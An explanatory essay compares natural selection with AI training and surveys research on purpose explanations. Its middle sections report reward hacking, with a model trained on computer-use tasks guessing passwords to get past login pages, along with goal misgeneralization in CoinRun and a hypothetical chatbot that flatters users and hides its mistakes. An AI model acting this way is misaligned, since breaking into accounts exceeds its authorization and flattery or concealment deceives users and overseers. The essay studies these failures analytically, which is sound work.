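# How people understand natural selection and AI training as optimization without intention

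## How natural selection and machine training work

Natural selection and the training of AI models both produce complicated, useful results through a long series of small changes that nobody plans one by one. The parts of an eye fit together as if an engineer had drawn them up, but there was no engineer. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write a working computer program, although none of its makers wrote down the rules it follows in doing so. Both processes are cases of optimization: something changes repeatedly in such a way that a measured score tends to improve, whether or not anyone intends each change. (In nature nobody does the measuring. The score is simply how many offspring an organism leaves.)

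People often explain a useful thing by saying what it is for, which psychologists call a teleological explanation. This works for a kettle, because somebody made it to boil water. The same reasoning about living things leads to the argument from design, which treats the fit between organisms and their surroundings as evidence of a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents Darwin's theory as the first and only scientific alternative to that argument.

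AI training is harder to describe as optimization without intention than natural selection is, because it involves people with purposes. A company wants a product that customers will pay for, and its staff choose the data and the scoring. But they do not choose the individual adjustments to the model, and they often learn the combined effect of those adjustments only by testing the finished model.

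### Natural selection

Most organisms produce far more young than can survive. An oyster may release 114 million eggs in one spawning, according to *Understanding Natural Selection* (2009), a review in a journal on evolution education. If the number of oysters stays roughly steady, an average of only two offspring per pair live to breed successfully.

Which individuals breed is only partly luck. Individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in some of these respects (inheritance), and some of the inherited differences affect how many young an individual leaves (unequal reproduction). None of these conditions is enough alone, but when all three hold, the traits of the individuals that reproduce more will, on average, be more common in the next generation.

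A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that 100 beetles live on brown soil, 20 of them brown and 80 green, and that birds spot the green ones more easily. Of the brown beetles 60% survive to breed, and of the green ones 40%. That leaves 12 brown beetles and 32 green ones, 44 in all. If the survivors breed equally well and the young have their parents' colour, the brown share of the next generation is

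0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%.

With the same survival rates, brown reaches 36% in the generation after that, then 46%, then 56%, and about 94% after ten generations. Only the ratio of the two survival rates matters. If the birds had been hungrier and only 30% of brown and 20% of green beetles had survived, brown would still have gone from 20% to 27%.

The proportion of brown beetles changed, but no individual beetle changed colour. As the review puts it, "Organisms do not evolve; populations evolve." No beetle turned brown because it needed to hide, and the birds were looking for food, not trying to change the beetle population.

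The calculation starts with brown beetles already present, so it leaves out where they came from. New inherited variants arise through mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, and through the reshuffling of existing variants in sexual reproduction. When biologists call mutation random, they mean that whether a mutation would help its bearer doesn't affect whether it occurs. Most mutations have no effect on survival or reproduction, and most of the rest are harmful, but a few help. Helpful mutations tend to spread as brown did, and later mutations then occur in a population that already carries them. Repeated over a very long time, this process can build something as intricate as an eye. Adaptation therefore doesn't happen by chance, because selection among these random variants is not itself random.

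Under natural selection, a trait's future usefulness also does not help it spread. If the soil turns green next year, a mostly brown population will be poorly camouflaged, because its colour reflects the soil on which its ancestors lived. A trait that helps an animal live longer spreads only if the animal also leaves more young, and a trait that shortens life can spread if it makes the animal leave enough extra young.

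### Gradient descent

A modern AI model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training changes the weights, which start at arbitrary values that produce worthless predictions.

The usual method is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the measured error. For a simple example with a single weight, *w*, suppose the error is (*w* − 3)² and *w* starts at 0, so the error is 9. The slope of the error is 2(*w* − 3), which is −6 at *w* = 0. A negative slope means that the error falls as *w* rises, so *w* should increase. The method multiplies the slope by a small number that the developers chose beforehand, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the old value,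 which gives 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6. The error is now (0.6 − 3)² = 5.76, and the procedure repeats from *w* = 0.6.

| Steps taken | *w* | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.76 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 3.69 | −3.84 |
| 3 | 1.464 | 2.36 | −3.07 |

Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so the steps get shorter as the error shrinks. After ten steps, *w* is about 2.68. With a step size of 1.1 instead of 0.1, the first step would move *w* from 0 to 6.6, where the error is almost 13, which is larger than at the start.

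In this example anyone can see from the formula that the answer is 3, but no one knows in advance which weight values would make a real model predict text well. The largest model in the K2-Horizon family, which a university laboratory in Abu Dhabi released in 2026, has about 379 billion weights. A computer can still work out the slope for every weight at its current value and move each one a little. People chose the error formula, the data and the step size, but no one chose the value 0.6 in the example, and no one chooses any of the billions of new values that each step produces in a real training run.

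When a language model learns to predict text, the standard measure of its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has an error of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.1 has an error of about 2.3. The formula does not include grammar or facts about the world, but a model gets better at both because they make text easier to predict.

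### Reinforcement learning

Calculating prediction error requires a right answer for each token. Many tasks have no such answers, but their final results can be checked, for example by testing whether a program runs. Reinforcement learning is the method for these tasks. A system tries actions, and those followed by higher reward become more likely.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The model receives a prompt and generates several responses, and each response gets a score. The training software then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable, and the loop starts over. The adjustment is still a gradient step of the kind described above, but its direction comes from scoring the model's own responses rather than its predictions of somebody else's text.

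GRPO and its variants, a widely used family of algorithms, compare each attempt's score with the average for its group, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains. If a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and a checking program gives two of them 1 point each and the other six 0, the average is 0.25. The two correct attempts are 0.75 above the average, so the update makes them considerably more likely. The six wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become somewhat less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Because the score applies to the whole attempt and doesn't identify which sentences made a solution correct, a useless habit that happens to appear mostly in successful attempts can become more likely along with the useful ones.

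Scores come from two main sources, both described in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule compares the output with a reference answer.

Since reward acts on what a model already does, behaviour that never occurs is hard to reinforce. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. They prepared one version that already produced the line fairly often and another that almost never did. When only the complete line earned a reward, the first version learned quickly and the second learned nothing. Among unprepared models, one with a starting probability of about 3.5% showed no visible progress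 for 40 steps and then succeeded, while a smaller one at about 0.5% failed. When the reward gave partial credit for coming close, however, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that had been extremely rare at the start.

Verma (2026) measured a similar effect on a small budget in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook built around failed training runs. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that a model solved on its first attempt by about two percentage points, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the range of problems it could solve had narrowed slightly.

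### How a language model passes from prediction to reward

Current language models go through both kinds of training. The fullest recent account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team describes the sequence for its largest model. The team's laboratory, in Abu Dhabi, published its data and code as well as its models.

Training began with pretraining, in which the model learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it generated by other models. This stage took most of the computing power and supplied most of the model's knowledge. Mid-training kept the same objective for another 1.9 trillion tokens but used more carefully selected material and much longer documents. The team then changed the objective and trained five separate copies by reinforcement learning, one each for search, office work, using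 software tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including knowing when not to answer). Each copy acted in a setting such as a search engine or a simulated customer, and a checking program scored the outcome. The team merged the five sets of weights into one model in a few minutes, tested it, and filled the remaining gaps with a last round of training on example solutions.

Verma notes that a freshly pretrained model, given a quiz question, may well respond with more quiz questions, because quiz pages usually continue that way. Further training, which developers call post-training, makes it answer the question as an assistant would.

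The order of the later stages varies between developers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put the example solutions first, then training on preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning last. For their 32-billion-weight reasoning model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Prediction and reward can also be combined. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* describes a method that hides a passage of ordinary text and rewards the model for reconstructing it. Commercial developers publish much less, but the training they describe follows the same outline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports pretraining on a mix of public, private and synthetic data, followed by post-training meant to make the model an assistant with the values the company has set out.

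Training a model takes a lot of planning. The K2 Team ran small experiments to choose the mix of data before the main run, and monitored test results throughout. But people plan only the data, scores and schedules, while the gradients determine how the weights change.

### Intention, objective and learned goal

An AI system's "purpose" can mean what its developers intend, its training objective, or its learned goal. The training objective is the score that training pushes up or down, such as reward or prediction error. The learned goal is an aim that the trained model itself pursues. The three coincide only sometimes, though it is easy to assume that they always do.

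A video game called CoinRun shows how the learned goal can differ from both the designers' intention and the training objective. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the researchers wanted an agent that collects the coin and rewarded it for doing that, so intention and objective agreed. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, so going right earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still played skillfully, but it was pursuing a different goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes such goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal, from plain incompetence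 in a new situation.

The result is slightly less clear-cut than most retellings suggest. The 2021 researchers calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin entirely would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. "Go right" describes most of what the agent had learned, but apparently not all of it. The problem was also fairly easy to fix in this game. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that turned back for the coin after receiving one extra piece of information, which was enough to settle which of two candidate rewards was correct. Both fixes depend on someone having noticed that the training levels left two goals indistinguishable.

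In other cases the objective itself differs from what the developers wanted. Verma reports a run in which the training score held steady at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A larger example comes from the training of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic trained the model to operate ordinary computer programs through the screen, and in a small fraction of the tasks the model met a login page without having been given a password. It could get through and earn the reward by guessing a common password, which nobody had meant to reward. The company then built a test from tasks without this flaw in their training history, and the model tried to guess login details in every run. All the other Claude models in the comparison did the same, so the result does not establish how much the flawed tasks contributed. After an audit, Anthropic concluded that around half of its computer-use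 environments either rewarded some form of cheating or made it possible, and temporarily removed them from future training runs.

The test does not show whether a model that guesses passwords has the *goal* of getting past login pages or only a habit of trying. Observers infer a learned goal from behaviour, preferably from behaviour in situations where different goals would lead to different actions, as with the moved coin.

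Developers' intentions are easier to find, because developers can write them down. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that they want Anthropic's models to be honest and helpful and not to undermine human oversight, and they warn that the company's training methods are "imperfect and imprecise". Gradient descent cannot act on such a document directly, so these intentions can shape what a model learns only after someone turns them into scores or training text. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it trained models on generated documents about the constitution that resembled ordinary pretraining text. The models behaved better afterwards, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

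Natural selection is a partial parallel to AI training. Traits spread when they lead to more offspring, so reproduction roughly corresponds to the training objective. Animals seek food, mates, warmth and safety because, in their ancestors' environment, individuals that sought these things left more young. They do not try to maximise their number of descendants. A neutered cat still stalks birds, although eating them can no longer add to its descendants. Its appetite corresponds to the learned goal and, like the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, persists after its link to the original score is gone. Natural selection has no counterpart to the developers' intention, since nobody intended cats to reproduce in the way that a company intends its model to be honest.

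## Three kinds of purpose explanation

It seems natural to say that cats have sharp claws in order to catch prey, even though nobody intended cats to hunt. Researchers who study how students learn evolution have often treated such sentences as misconceptions because they explain a trait by what it is for. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, argues that such explanations can be correct, as when we say that people have hearts in order to pump blood. In his view, students go wrong when they assume that somebody designed hearts for this purpose, or that hearts appeared because bodies needed them.

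Kampourakis separates two inferences that people usually make together. A person who knows that hearts pump blood infers that hearts exist in order to pump blood. The person then infers how this usefulness caused hearts to exist. Kampourakis accepts the inference about purpose and looks for errors in the causal explanation.

### Design, need and selection

Kampourakis compares the possible causes using a population of green and brown beetles, like the one in the calculation above, that ends up all brown.

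In a design explanation, a trait exists because an outside agent intended it. For example, God or Nature wanted the beetles to survive and so turned them from green to brown.

In a need explanation, a trait exists because its bearer wanted or needed it. For example, a student might say that green beetles became brown because they had to hide from birds. Kampourakis classes this as design too, with the intention located in the organism. That use of "design" is too broad, since the student may only be thinking that bodies respond to demands, as skin tans in the sun. But a tan develops within one lifetime and parents do not pass it on, so that kind of change cannot turn a population brown.

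In a selection explanation, a trait exists because earlier instances of it had effects that caused it to be kept or copied. For example, some beetles were already brown, and birds ate more of the green ones, so the brown ones left more offspring.

*The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (Varella, 2018) collects 13 ways of classifying this kind of reasoning. Most classify it by what people attribute to a thing, such as a function, a goal or a belief. Kampourakis instead classifies it by what people think caused the trait, which is more useful for finding out whether someone understands selection.

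A kind of explanation can be right for one object and wrong for another. Engineers made an airliner's wings large enough to lift it, so a design explanation of their size is correct. Birds also have wings, but penguins swim with theirs, and ostriches use theirs for neither flying nor swimming. Kampourakis therefore accepts design explanations only for artifacts, selection explanations only for organisms, and need explanations for neither.

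### From an effect to a purpose

For the beetles, the selection explanation runs as follows:

1. Some beetles in the population are brown.
2. Brown colour hides a beetle on brown soil.
3. Hiding helps brown beetles, because birds catch fewer of them.
4. Selection therefore favours brown.
5. So brown beetles are common because brown colour hides them.

Kampourakis argues that if the last step is true, it is legitimate to say that the beetles are brown in order to hide. A beetle that hatches today is brown because brown colour hid its ancestors, whether or not it will hide this beetle. The explanation therefore doesn't require a future benefit to cause a present trait. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists such backward causation as one of the standard worries about purpose language.

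The fourth step has to describe something that really happened. Suppose a flood had drowned most of the green beetles by chance. Brown colour would hide the survivors just as well, but it would not be common *because* it hid them. Kampourakis accepts that a feature exists in order to do something only if selection favoured it for doing that.

The argument rests on an account of function that the philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. According to Wright, the function of a thing X is F if X is there because it does F, and F is a result of X's being there. Pumping blood and making a thumping sound are both results of having a heart, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is the heart's function. The definition also fits artifacts. A kettle has a heating element because heating elements boil water, and its maker chose one for that reason.

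Wright's formula doesn't specify how doing F leads to X's being there, so it covers both a maker's choice and natural selection. Later philosophers developed the biological version into the selected effects theory. *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, by García-Valdecasas and Deacon, describes this as the most widely accepted historical theory of function, but rejects it.

### Cummins's objection

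Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denied that the function of a natural thing explains why it is there. He gave the example of someone asking why a sundial has an upright part. "Because it casts a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer, but only because somebody put the part there believing it would do so. Now suppose the upright part is a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic. Local people have told the time by it for centuries, so its function is to show the time, but that is not why it is there. Hearts are like the fallen stone in that nobody put them there.

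Cummins anticipated and rejected the reply that natural selection takes the place of the sundial maker. An organism has the structures that its inherited genes specify. Mutation changes those genes without regard to usefulness, so a beetle with genes for brown will be brown whether or not that helps it. Cummins wrote that "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set," meaning that selection affects how many organisms inherit a given genetic plan but doesn't change the plan itself.

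Cummins's biological example is the contractile vacuole, a tiny pump in some single-celled organisms. In fresh water, it expels excess water that seeps in. Some marine species have the same pump, although they tend to lose water instead. Since the pump probably has the same origin in both, Cummins concluded that its usefulness in fresh water cannot explain its presence. The example would not count against Wright's account if the marine species had inherited the pump from freshwater ancestors, much as ostriches inherited wings from birds that flew.

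Cummins is right about where variants come from, since the birds had nothing to do with the first brown beetles. But if the birds had caught the same proportion of each colour, brown could have become more common only by chance. Selection therefore explains why brown persisted and spread, and "trimming the set" is a fair description of how. Cummins allowed that selection can explain why a certain *kind* of organism is still around, but denied that it explains why organisms of that kind have the structure.

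The philosopher Elliott Sober later defended a related claim about individuals. If selection had favoured green, a particular brown beetle would still have been brown, or would never have existed. Sober concluded that selection does not explain why that beetle is brown rather than green. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, replies that this test rules out too much. Suppose a dark moth has dark parents and lives where pale moths always die before breeding. If its parents had been pale, the moth would never have existed. By Sober's test, the parents' genes therefore do not explain the moth's colour either, which is absurd. Birch adopts a different test, under which selection can help to explain an individual's traits, but philosophers still disagree about what counts as an explanation.

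In *Neo-teleology* (2002), Cummins raised another objection, about complex organs. He argued that flight does not explain why wings spread among sparrows, because nobody believes that the first winged sparrow displaced wingless ones. The competing birds had slightly different wings, all of which allowed flight.

Birch (2009), in *Teleological Explanation*, accepts that this is a serious problem for the selected effects theory of wings and hearts. It is not a problem for traits that did have rivals, such as the brown beetles' colour or red flowers among flowers of other colours. Even for hearts, selection of efficient ones over inefficient ones can explain why hearts pump well.

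Birch also argues that wings as a whole exist for flying because many rounds of selection built them. He compares the process to a ball that rolls to the lowest point of a landscape. We can explain where the ball stops without knowing where it started if it would have ended up there from most places. Similarly, if each small improvement in flight leads to more offspring and conditions stay fairly steady, many different histories will end in working wings. This also weakens the point about genetic plans, because selection affects which plans survive to mutate further, even though it doesn't rewrite any single plan.

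Selection can be more complicated than in the beetle example. If the birds learned to look for whichever colour was more common, brown would lose its advantage as it spread, and the two colours might persist side by side. Brown's camouflage on brown soil would then be a poor explanation of the mixture. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, argue that such feedback is very common in nature, and that explaining a trait by its benefit alone then leaves out the most important part of its history. They concede that the benefit can explain the trait in simpler cases.

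So the objection mostly doesn't apply to the beetles. "In order to hide" fairly summarizes why brown became common among them, though not how the first brown beetle arose. An "in order to" explanation of wings summarizes a much longer history, and such explanations can mislead where feedback is strong.

### A chatbot that flatters

Two kinds of explanation in Kampourakis's scheme may be correct for a chatbot. A design explanation may be correct because a chatbot is an artifact, and a selection explanation may be correct because its makers do not choose its weights one by one. Suppose a user submits a dull short story and the chatbot calls it brilliant. Further tests show that it praises most people's work, good or bad.

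On a design explanation, the company wanted the chatbot to flatter users because flattered customers come back. The best evidence would be documents from before the behaviour appeared, such as instructions to staff to reward praise, or a hidden instruction telling the chatbot to compliment users. Evidence that the company profits from flattery is much weaker, since people can profit from things they did not plan. Like the villagers who found a use for the fallen stone, managers might have discovered the flattery after training and decided to keep it. Their intention would then explain why it stayed but not how it began.

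In a need explanation, the chatbot flatters because it wants to be liked. This idea deserves more attention here than it does with beetles, because a beetle cannot change colour by wanting to, but wanting something often does cause behaviour. People flatter one another for this reason. In the terms used earlier, approval would be a learned goal.

To test whether a chatbot pursues approval, researchers would need situations in which flattery does not win approval, much as moving the coin separated two goals in CoinRun. They could have the user say that praise is annoying and only blunt criticism is welcome. A chatbot that pursued approval should become blunt, while one that praised only out of habit might continue. Bluntness alone would not show that the chatbot pursued approval, because it might simply be following instructions. The case would be stronger if it also sought approval in other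 ways, such as by hiding its mistakes. A statement from the chatbot that it likes to be liked would be weak evidence, since it learned from human writing, which is full of such remarks. A need does not explain the flattery unless it is accompanied by a want. The product may need happy customers to survive, but that need does not by itself change the chatbot's weights.

In a selection explanation, the model flatters because flattering answers scored higher in training. If a model gives several answers about the same story and the flattering ones score above the group's average, the method described earlier makes them more likely and the frank ones less likely. This can happen without anyone wanting flattery or even noticing it, since the people who compared answers may have just enjoyed the friendlier ones.

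Researchers with access to the training records could check this by adding praise to otherwise identical answers and seeing whether the scores rise. They could also test saved versions of the model to see whether flattery increased during reinforcement learning. The best test would be to repeat the training with scores that give flattery no advantage, which biologists can rarely do with the history of a species. If the model flattered just as much before reinforcement learning began, it probably picked up the habit from human writing, and reward at most helped to preserve it. Cummins's point about origins applies here too. Reward mainly strengthens behaviour that a model already shows, just as the birds could favour brown only once there were brown beetles.

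More than one of these explanations can be true, because they can describe different steps in the same process. Evidence for one is therefore not automatically evidence against another. For example, a company might choose customer ratings as its score because it wants a flattering product. Flattering answers then earn higher ratings, and the training produces a model that seeks approval. But one explanation can also be true without the others. The company might oppose flattery and reward it by accident, and the model might acquire only a habit of flattering people, without seeking their approval.

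The remedy depends on which explanation is true. If flattery scored higher by accident, the obvious fix is to correct the scores. If the model has come to seek approval, penalising open praise might only teach it to please users in subtler ways.

### Why "in order to" is ambiguous

A believer in divine design, a student who thinks beetles change colour when they need to, and a biologist might all say that the beetles are brown in order to hide from birds, because the phrase states a purpose without giving the cause. People can also express a misunderstanding of selection without using any purpose words. "As the birds arrived, the beetles gradually turned brown" may express the transformational view, the mistaken belief that species adapt because their individual members change. Experiments that count teleological answers therefore do not directly measure how many people misunderstand selection.

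Follow-up questions can reveal which cause a speaker has in mind. Kampourakis suggests asking why dolphins lack gills. If organisms had whatever they needed, dolphins would have gills, as sharks do, because both live under water. Selection can explain both the shark's gills and the dolphin's lungs, since dolphins descend from air-breathing land animals. He also recalls a documentary in which orcas drowned a newborn grey whale that gills would have saved. He proposes these questions for teaching the distinction, but says researchers still have to test whether they work.

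"The chatbot flatters people in order to keep them happy" needs to be clarified in the same way. A listener could ask whether the chatbot would still flatter people if the company had never wanted it to, if frank answers had scored higher in training, or if the user hated praise. A speaker who thinks it would stop only if the user hated praise is probably imagining a chatbot that wants to be liked.

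## Experiments on purpose explanations in children and adults

Saying that beetles are brown "in order to hide" can be shorthand for a correct explanation. But nobody designed rocks or clouds, and they do not leave offspring, so a purpose cannot explain why a rock is pointed or why a cloud rains. Psychologists have therefore used rocks and clouds to test how readily people mistakenly explain things by purpose.

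The psychologist Deborah Kelemen used the term "promiscuous teleology" for the tendency to attribute purposes to things of all kinds. She and others later made the stronger claim that purpose is the default explanation even for adults, so that it comes to mind first and educated people have to suppress it before they can give a better one. Purpose explanations could easily be common without being a default in this sense. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but nobody supposes that those who know better have to suppress a natural tendency to think so.

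### What children say clouds and rocks are for

In *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, Kelemen (1999) showed photographs to sixteen four- and five-year-olds and sixteen university students. The experimenter first explained that a puppet wasn't very smart and sometimes asked silly questions that had no answer, and everyone practised telling him so. The puppet then pointed to a clock, a lion, a cloud or a mountain, or to part of one, and asked what it was for.

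Only five of the children called any question silly. The children said mountains were for climbing, clouds were for rain, and a lion was "to go in the zoo". They often admitted that they didn't know what an unfamiliar instrument was for, so they were not simply saying whatever came to mind. The students gave purposes to body parts and manufactured things about as often as the children did, but less often to mountains and clouds. They still named a purpose for 38% of the whole mountains and clouds.

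A child who says that mountains are for climbing may only mean that people climb them. Kelemen therefore asked 24 other children and 24 students directly whether things were made for a purpose. The experimenter sharpened a pencil and explained that the tip was made for writing, while the shavings were not made for anything, although somebody might find a use for them. Two characters then argued about each picture. One said, for example, that a cloud was made for something and that this was why it was here. The other replied that clouds can do various things but are not made for any of them. The children agreed that clouds and icebergs were made for something 73% of the time, and the students 33%. For a bump on a mountain, the figures were 83% and 12%.

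The children's answers hardly varied with the kind of object. They accepted a purpose for 77% of living things and 83% of artifacts such as jeans, and neither figure differed reliably from the 73% for clouds and icebergs. Promiscuous teleology predicts this, but children would also answer this way if they simply preferred the character who gave the more positive answer. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because no scored picture showed something that children were already known to consider purposeless. In a further experiment, an object was made for one activity and then used for another. Children, like adults, usually said it was for the activity it was made for, so they were not simply treating any use of an object as its purpose.

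Wording affected the adults too. They said that 69% of living things, such as tigers and trees, were "made for something". Kelemen suspects that some adults felt that saying otherwise would deny the value of life, and that the question touched on religious beliefs.

In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, Kelemen (1999) tested older children. Forty-eight pupils, in groups averaging about seven, eight and ten years old, saw pictures of prehistoric animals and of natural things found where the animals lived: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. Sixteen students did the same task on paper. Participants chose which of two answers to each question made the most sense. The physical answer to why the rock was pointy was that bits of stuff had piled up on top of one another for a long time. The purpose answer described a benefit either to the rock, which was pointy so that animals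 wouldn't sit on it and smash it, or to animals, which could scratch themselves on it when they itched.

To check that children were not treating the task as make-believe, Kelemen repeated it with new participants, who first heard how scientists think clouds form: the sun heats water, vapour rises and cools, and the drops collect. The experimenter then asked everyone to think like a scientist. The table shows how often participants chose purpose answers for the rock, pond, sand and stone.

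| Group | Without the cloud lesson | After the cloud lesson |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 years old | 71% | 68% |
| About 8 years old | 75% | 72% |
| About 10 years old | 57% | 44% |
| University students | 11% | 11% |

Random choices would score 50% on average. The seven- and eight-year-olds scored clearly above that in both experiments, and the ten-year-olds were at chance after the lesson. Overall, the lesson made no statistically significant difference. These results are good evidence that the children took the task seriously, but weaker evidence that their preference resists teaching, since a child can learn how clouds form and still know nothing about rocks.

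The choice of answers also favoured purpose. "Bits of stuff piled up" hardly explains a pointed shape, and a child who has never heard of erosion has to choose between that and a vivid story about a reptile with an itch. The results show that children accept purpose answers for rocks and prefer them to a thin physical answer, but not that they would come up with these purposes themselves. The puppet experiment comes closer to showing that because the children had to supply their own answers, although the puppet had asked them what things were for.

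### Two rival readings

Before these experiments, the psychologist Frank Keil (1992) had reported nearly the opposite. He asked children why plants or emeralds are green. They could choose between the answer that being green "helps there be more of them" and the answer that tiny parts mix together to give the colour. Second-graders (about eight years old) preferred the purpose answer for plants and the physical one for emeralds. Kindergartners had no significant preference. Keil concluded that children sense early on that the parts of living things serve purposes and the parts of rocks do not. Kelemen calls this position selective teleology.

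Kelemen objects to Keil's wording. People speak of helping plants but not of helping emeralds, so children may have matched the phrase to the living thing without thinking about purpose. The purpose answers in her own experiment used the neutral words "so that", and children of the same school year chose them for about three-quarters of the questions about rocks, ponds and sand. Her objection is fair, but if a few words, or a change from emeralds to rocks, can reverse what eight-year-olds say about stones, they may not have a settled belief about stones.

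Her results also show some of the selectivity Keil expected. Eight-year-olds preferred purposes that helped the animal itself, such as a long neck for catching fish, but were close to chance on purposes that helped its friends. After the cloud lesson, ten-year-olds rejected purposes that helped the animal's friends, as adults did. Children therefore seem to learn which purposes suit an animal fairly early, before they learn that rocks have no purpose.

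In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin doubt that purpose answers are about design. Suppose a child says that rainclouds are for giving animals water. On Kelemen's account, the child is treating the cloud as something like an artifact, but ojalehto, Waxman and Medin suggest that the child may be describing how the cloud matters to a thirsty animal. The purpose then belongs to the relation between the cloud and the animal, so one thing can have many purposes. A pine tree may be for nesting from a bird's point of view and for shade from another animal's, though nobody planted it for either purpose.

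ojalehto and colleagues look for an alternative for two reasons. First, infants distinguish animals from artifacts, so it would be strange for schoolchildren to confuse them. Second, many Indigenous people with little Western schooling know far more about plants and animals than most Western-educated adults, so it would be odd if they were the ones who misunderstood nature. For example, the Menominee, a Native American people, observe that porcupines may kill trees by stripping their bark but help the forest by letting in light. A psychologist might score the remark about helping the forest as a purpose statement, even though it describes the ecology accurately.

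This reading works well for clouds and animals. It works less well for rocks, which have no needs or point of view. Seven-year-olds in the first experiment preferred the explanation that a rock is pointy so that animals won't smash it over the explanation that it is pointy for scratching. The reading also has trouble explaining the children's response to the argument between the two characters. The character who denied that things were made for anything accepted that they could do things and that people could use them. That position leaves room for relations, but most children sided with the other character.

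But few of these experiments offered an answer that was both relational and causally correct. ojalehto and colleagues suggest adding such answers, for example that the Earth has trees because animals and insects pollinate them and scatter their seeds. If many children switched to those answers, their earlier preference would look more like an interest in relations than a belief in design.

### Schooling and Alzheimer's disease

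If children outgrow purpose explanations just by getting older, adults who never studied science should reject them as firmly as other adults do. *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation* (Casler and Kelemen, 2008) tested this in a Romani community on the edge of a city in central Romania. Sixteen of the adults averaged less than six years of school, and most had never had a science lesson. Nineteen others had nearly twelve years of school, including at least four with science. All of them answered questions in Romanian about rocks, ponds and long-necked animals.

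The less schooled adults chose purpose answers for 58% of the questions about non-living things, and the more schooled adults for 16%. American students had chosen them for 11%. Age made no difference once years of schooling were taken into account, so growing up is evidently not enough to make people reject purposes for non-living things.

The evidence that the less schooled adults *preferred* purposes is weaker, because 58% is not reliably different from the 50% that guessing would produce. Casler and Kelemen reply that purpose answers became steadily rarer as schooling increased, which would not happen if the answers were random. But that trend runs across both groups, and would also appear if people with little schooling guessed and people with more schooling knew the answer. A better reply is that the less schooled adults chose purposes more often than chance when a feature helped the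 animal that had it, so they had understood the task.

The groups differed in more than science lessons. People who have spent twelve years in school have also had practice at picking the answer a questioner wants. The less schooled adults heard the questions read aloud, while the others read them in a booklet. The results also do not fit the argument from Indigenous expertise well, since many of the participants worked in factories or construction and, as Casler and Kelemen point out, did not live especially close to nature.

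People with Alzheimer's disease offer another test, because the disease damages knowledge they once had. In a 2007 study, Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik found that patients accepted and preferred purpose explanations of natural things more than healthy people of the same age did. Casler and Kelemen take this as a sign that schooling covers up purpose thinking without replacing it. If physical explanations had replaced it, losing them should have left the patients with no explanation, not with the kind children give.

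That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because Alzheimer's disease also affects memory and attention, and "so that animals can drink" is easier to follow than an account of cold and warm air. As ojalehto and colleagues point out, the patients accepted more purpose statements than their healthy peers but were no more likely to mention a creator. This counts against the idea that purpose answers express belief in a designer.

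### Answering under time pressure

Most healthy, educated adults deny that rocks have a purpose when asked directly. To test whether these adults are suppressing a first impulse, psychologists give them only a few seconds to answer. The psychologists reason that suppressing an impulse takes time, so hurried people should express their first thoughts more often.

In the speeded judgment task, participants read short explanations one at a time and mark each as true or false. One group answers under a time limit and another answers without one. The test statements give nature a purpose that scientists reject, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Control statements show whether a participant can read and judge sentences at that speed. Some are true ("Women put on perfume in order to smell pleasant") and some are false ("Oceans have waves because they contain a lot of saltwater").

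Kelemen and Rosset (2009) projected the statements on a screen for groups of students, who ticked boxes on a sheet. Some groups saw each statement for 3.2 seconds, some for 5 seconds, and some without a limit. Students who had less time accepted more of certain false purpose statements. But the time limits were not strict, since students could keep thinking and ticking after a statement disappeared. This may be why their answers to the control statements stayed accurate.

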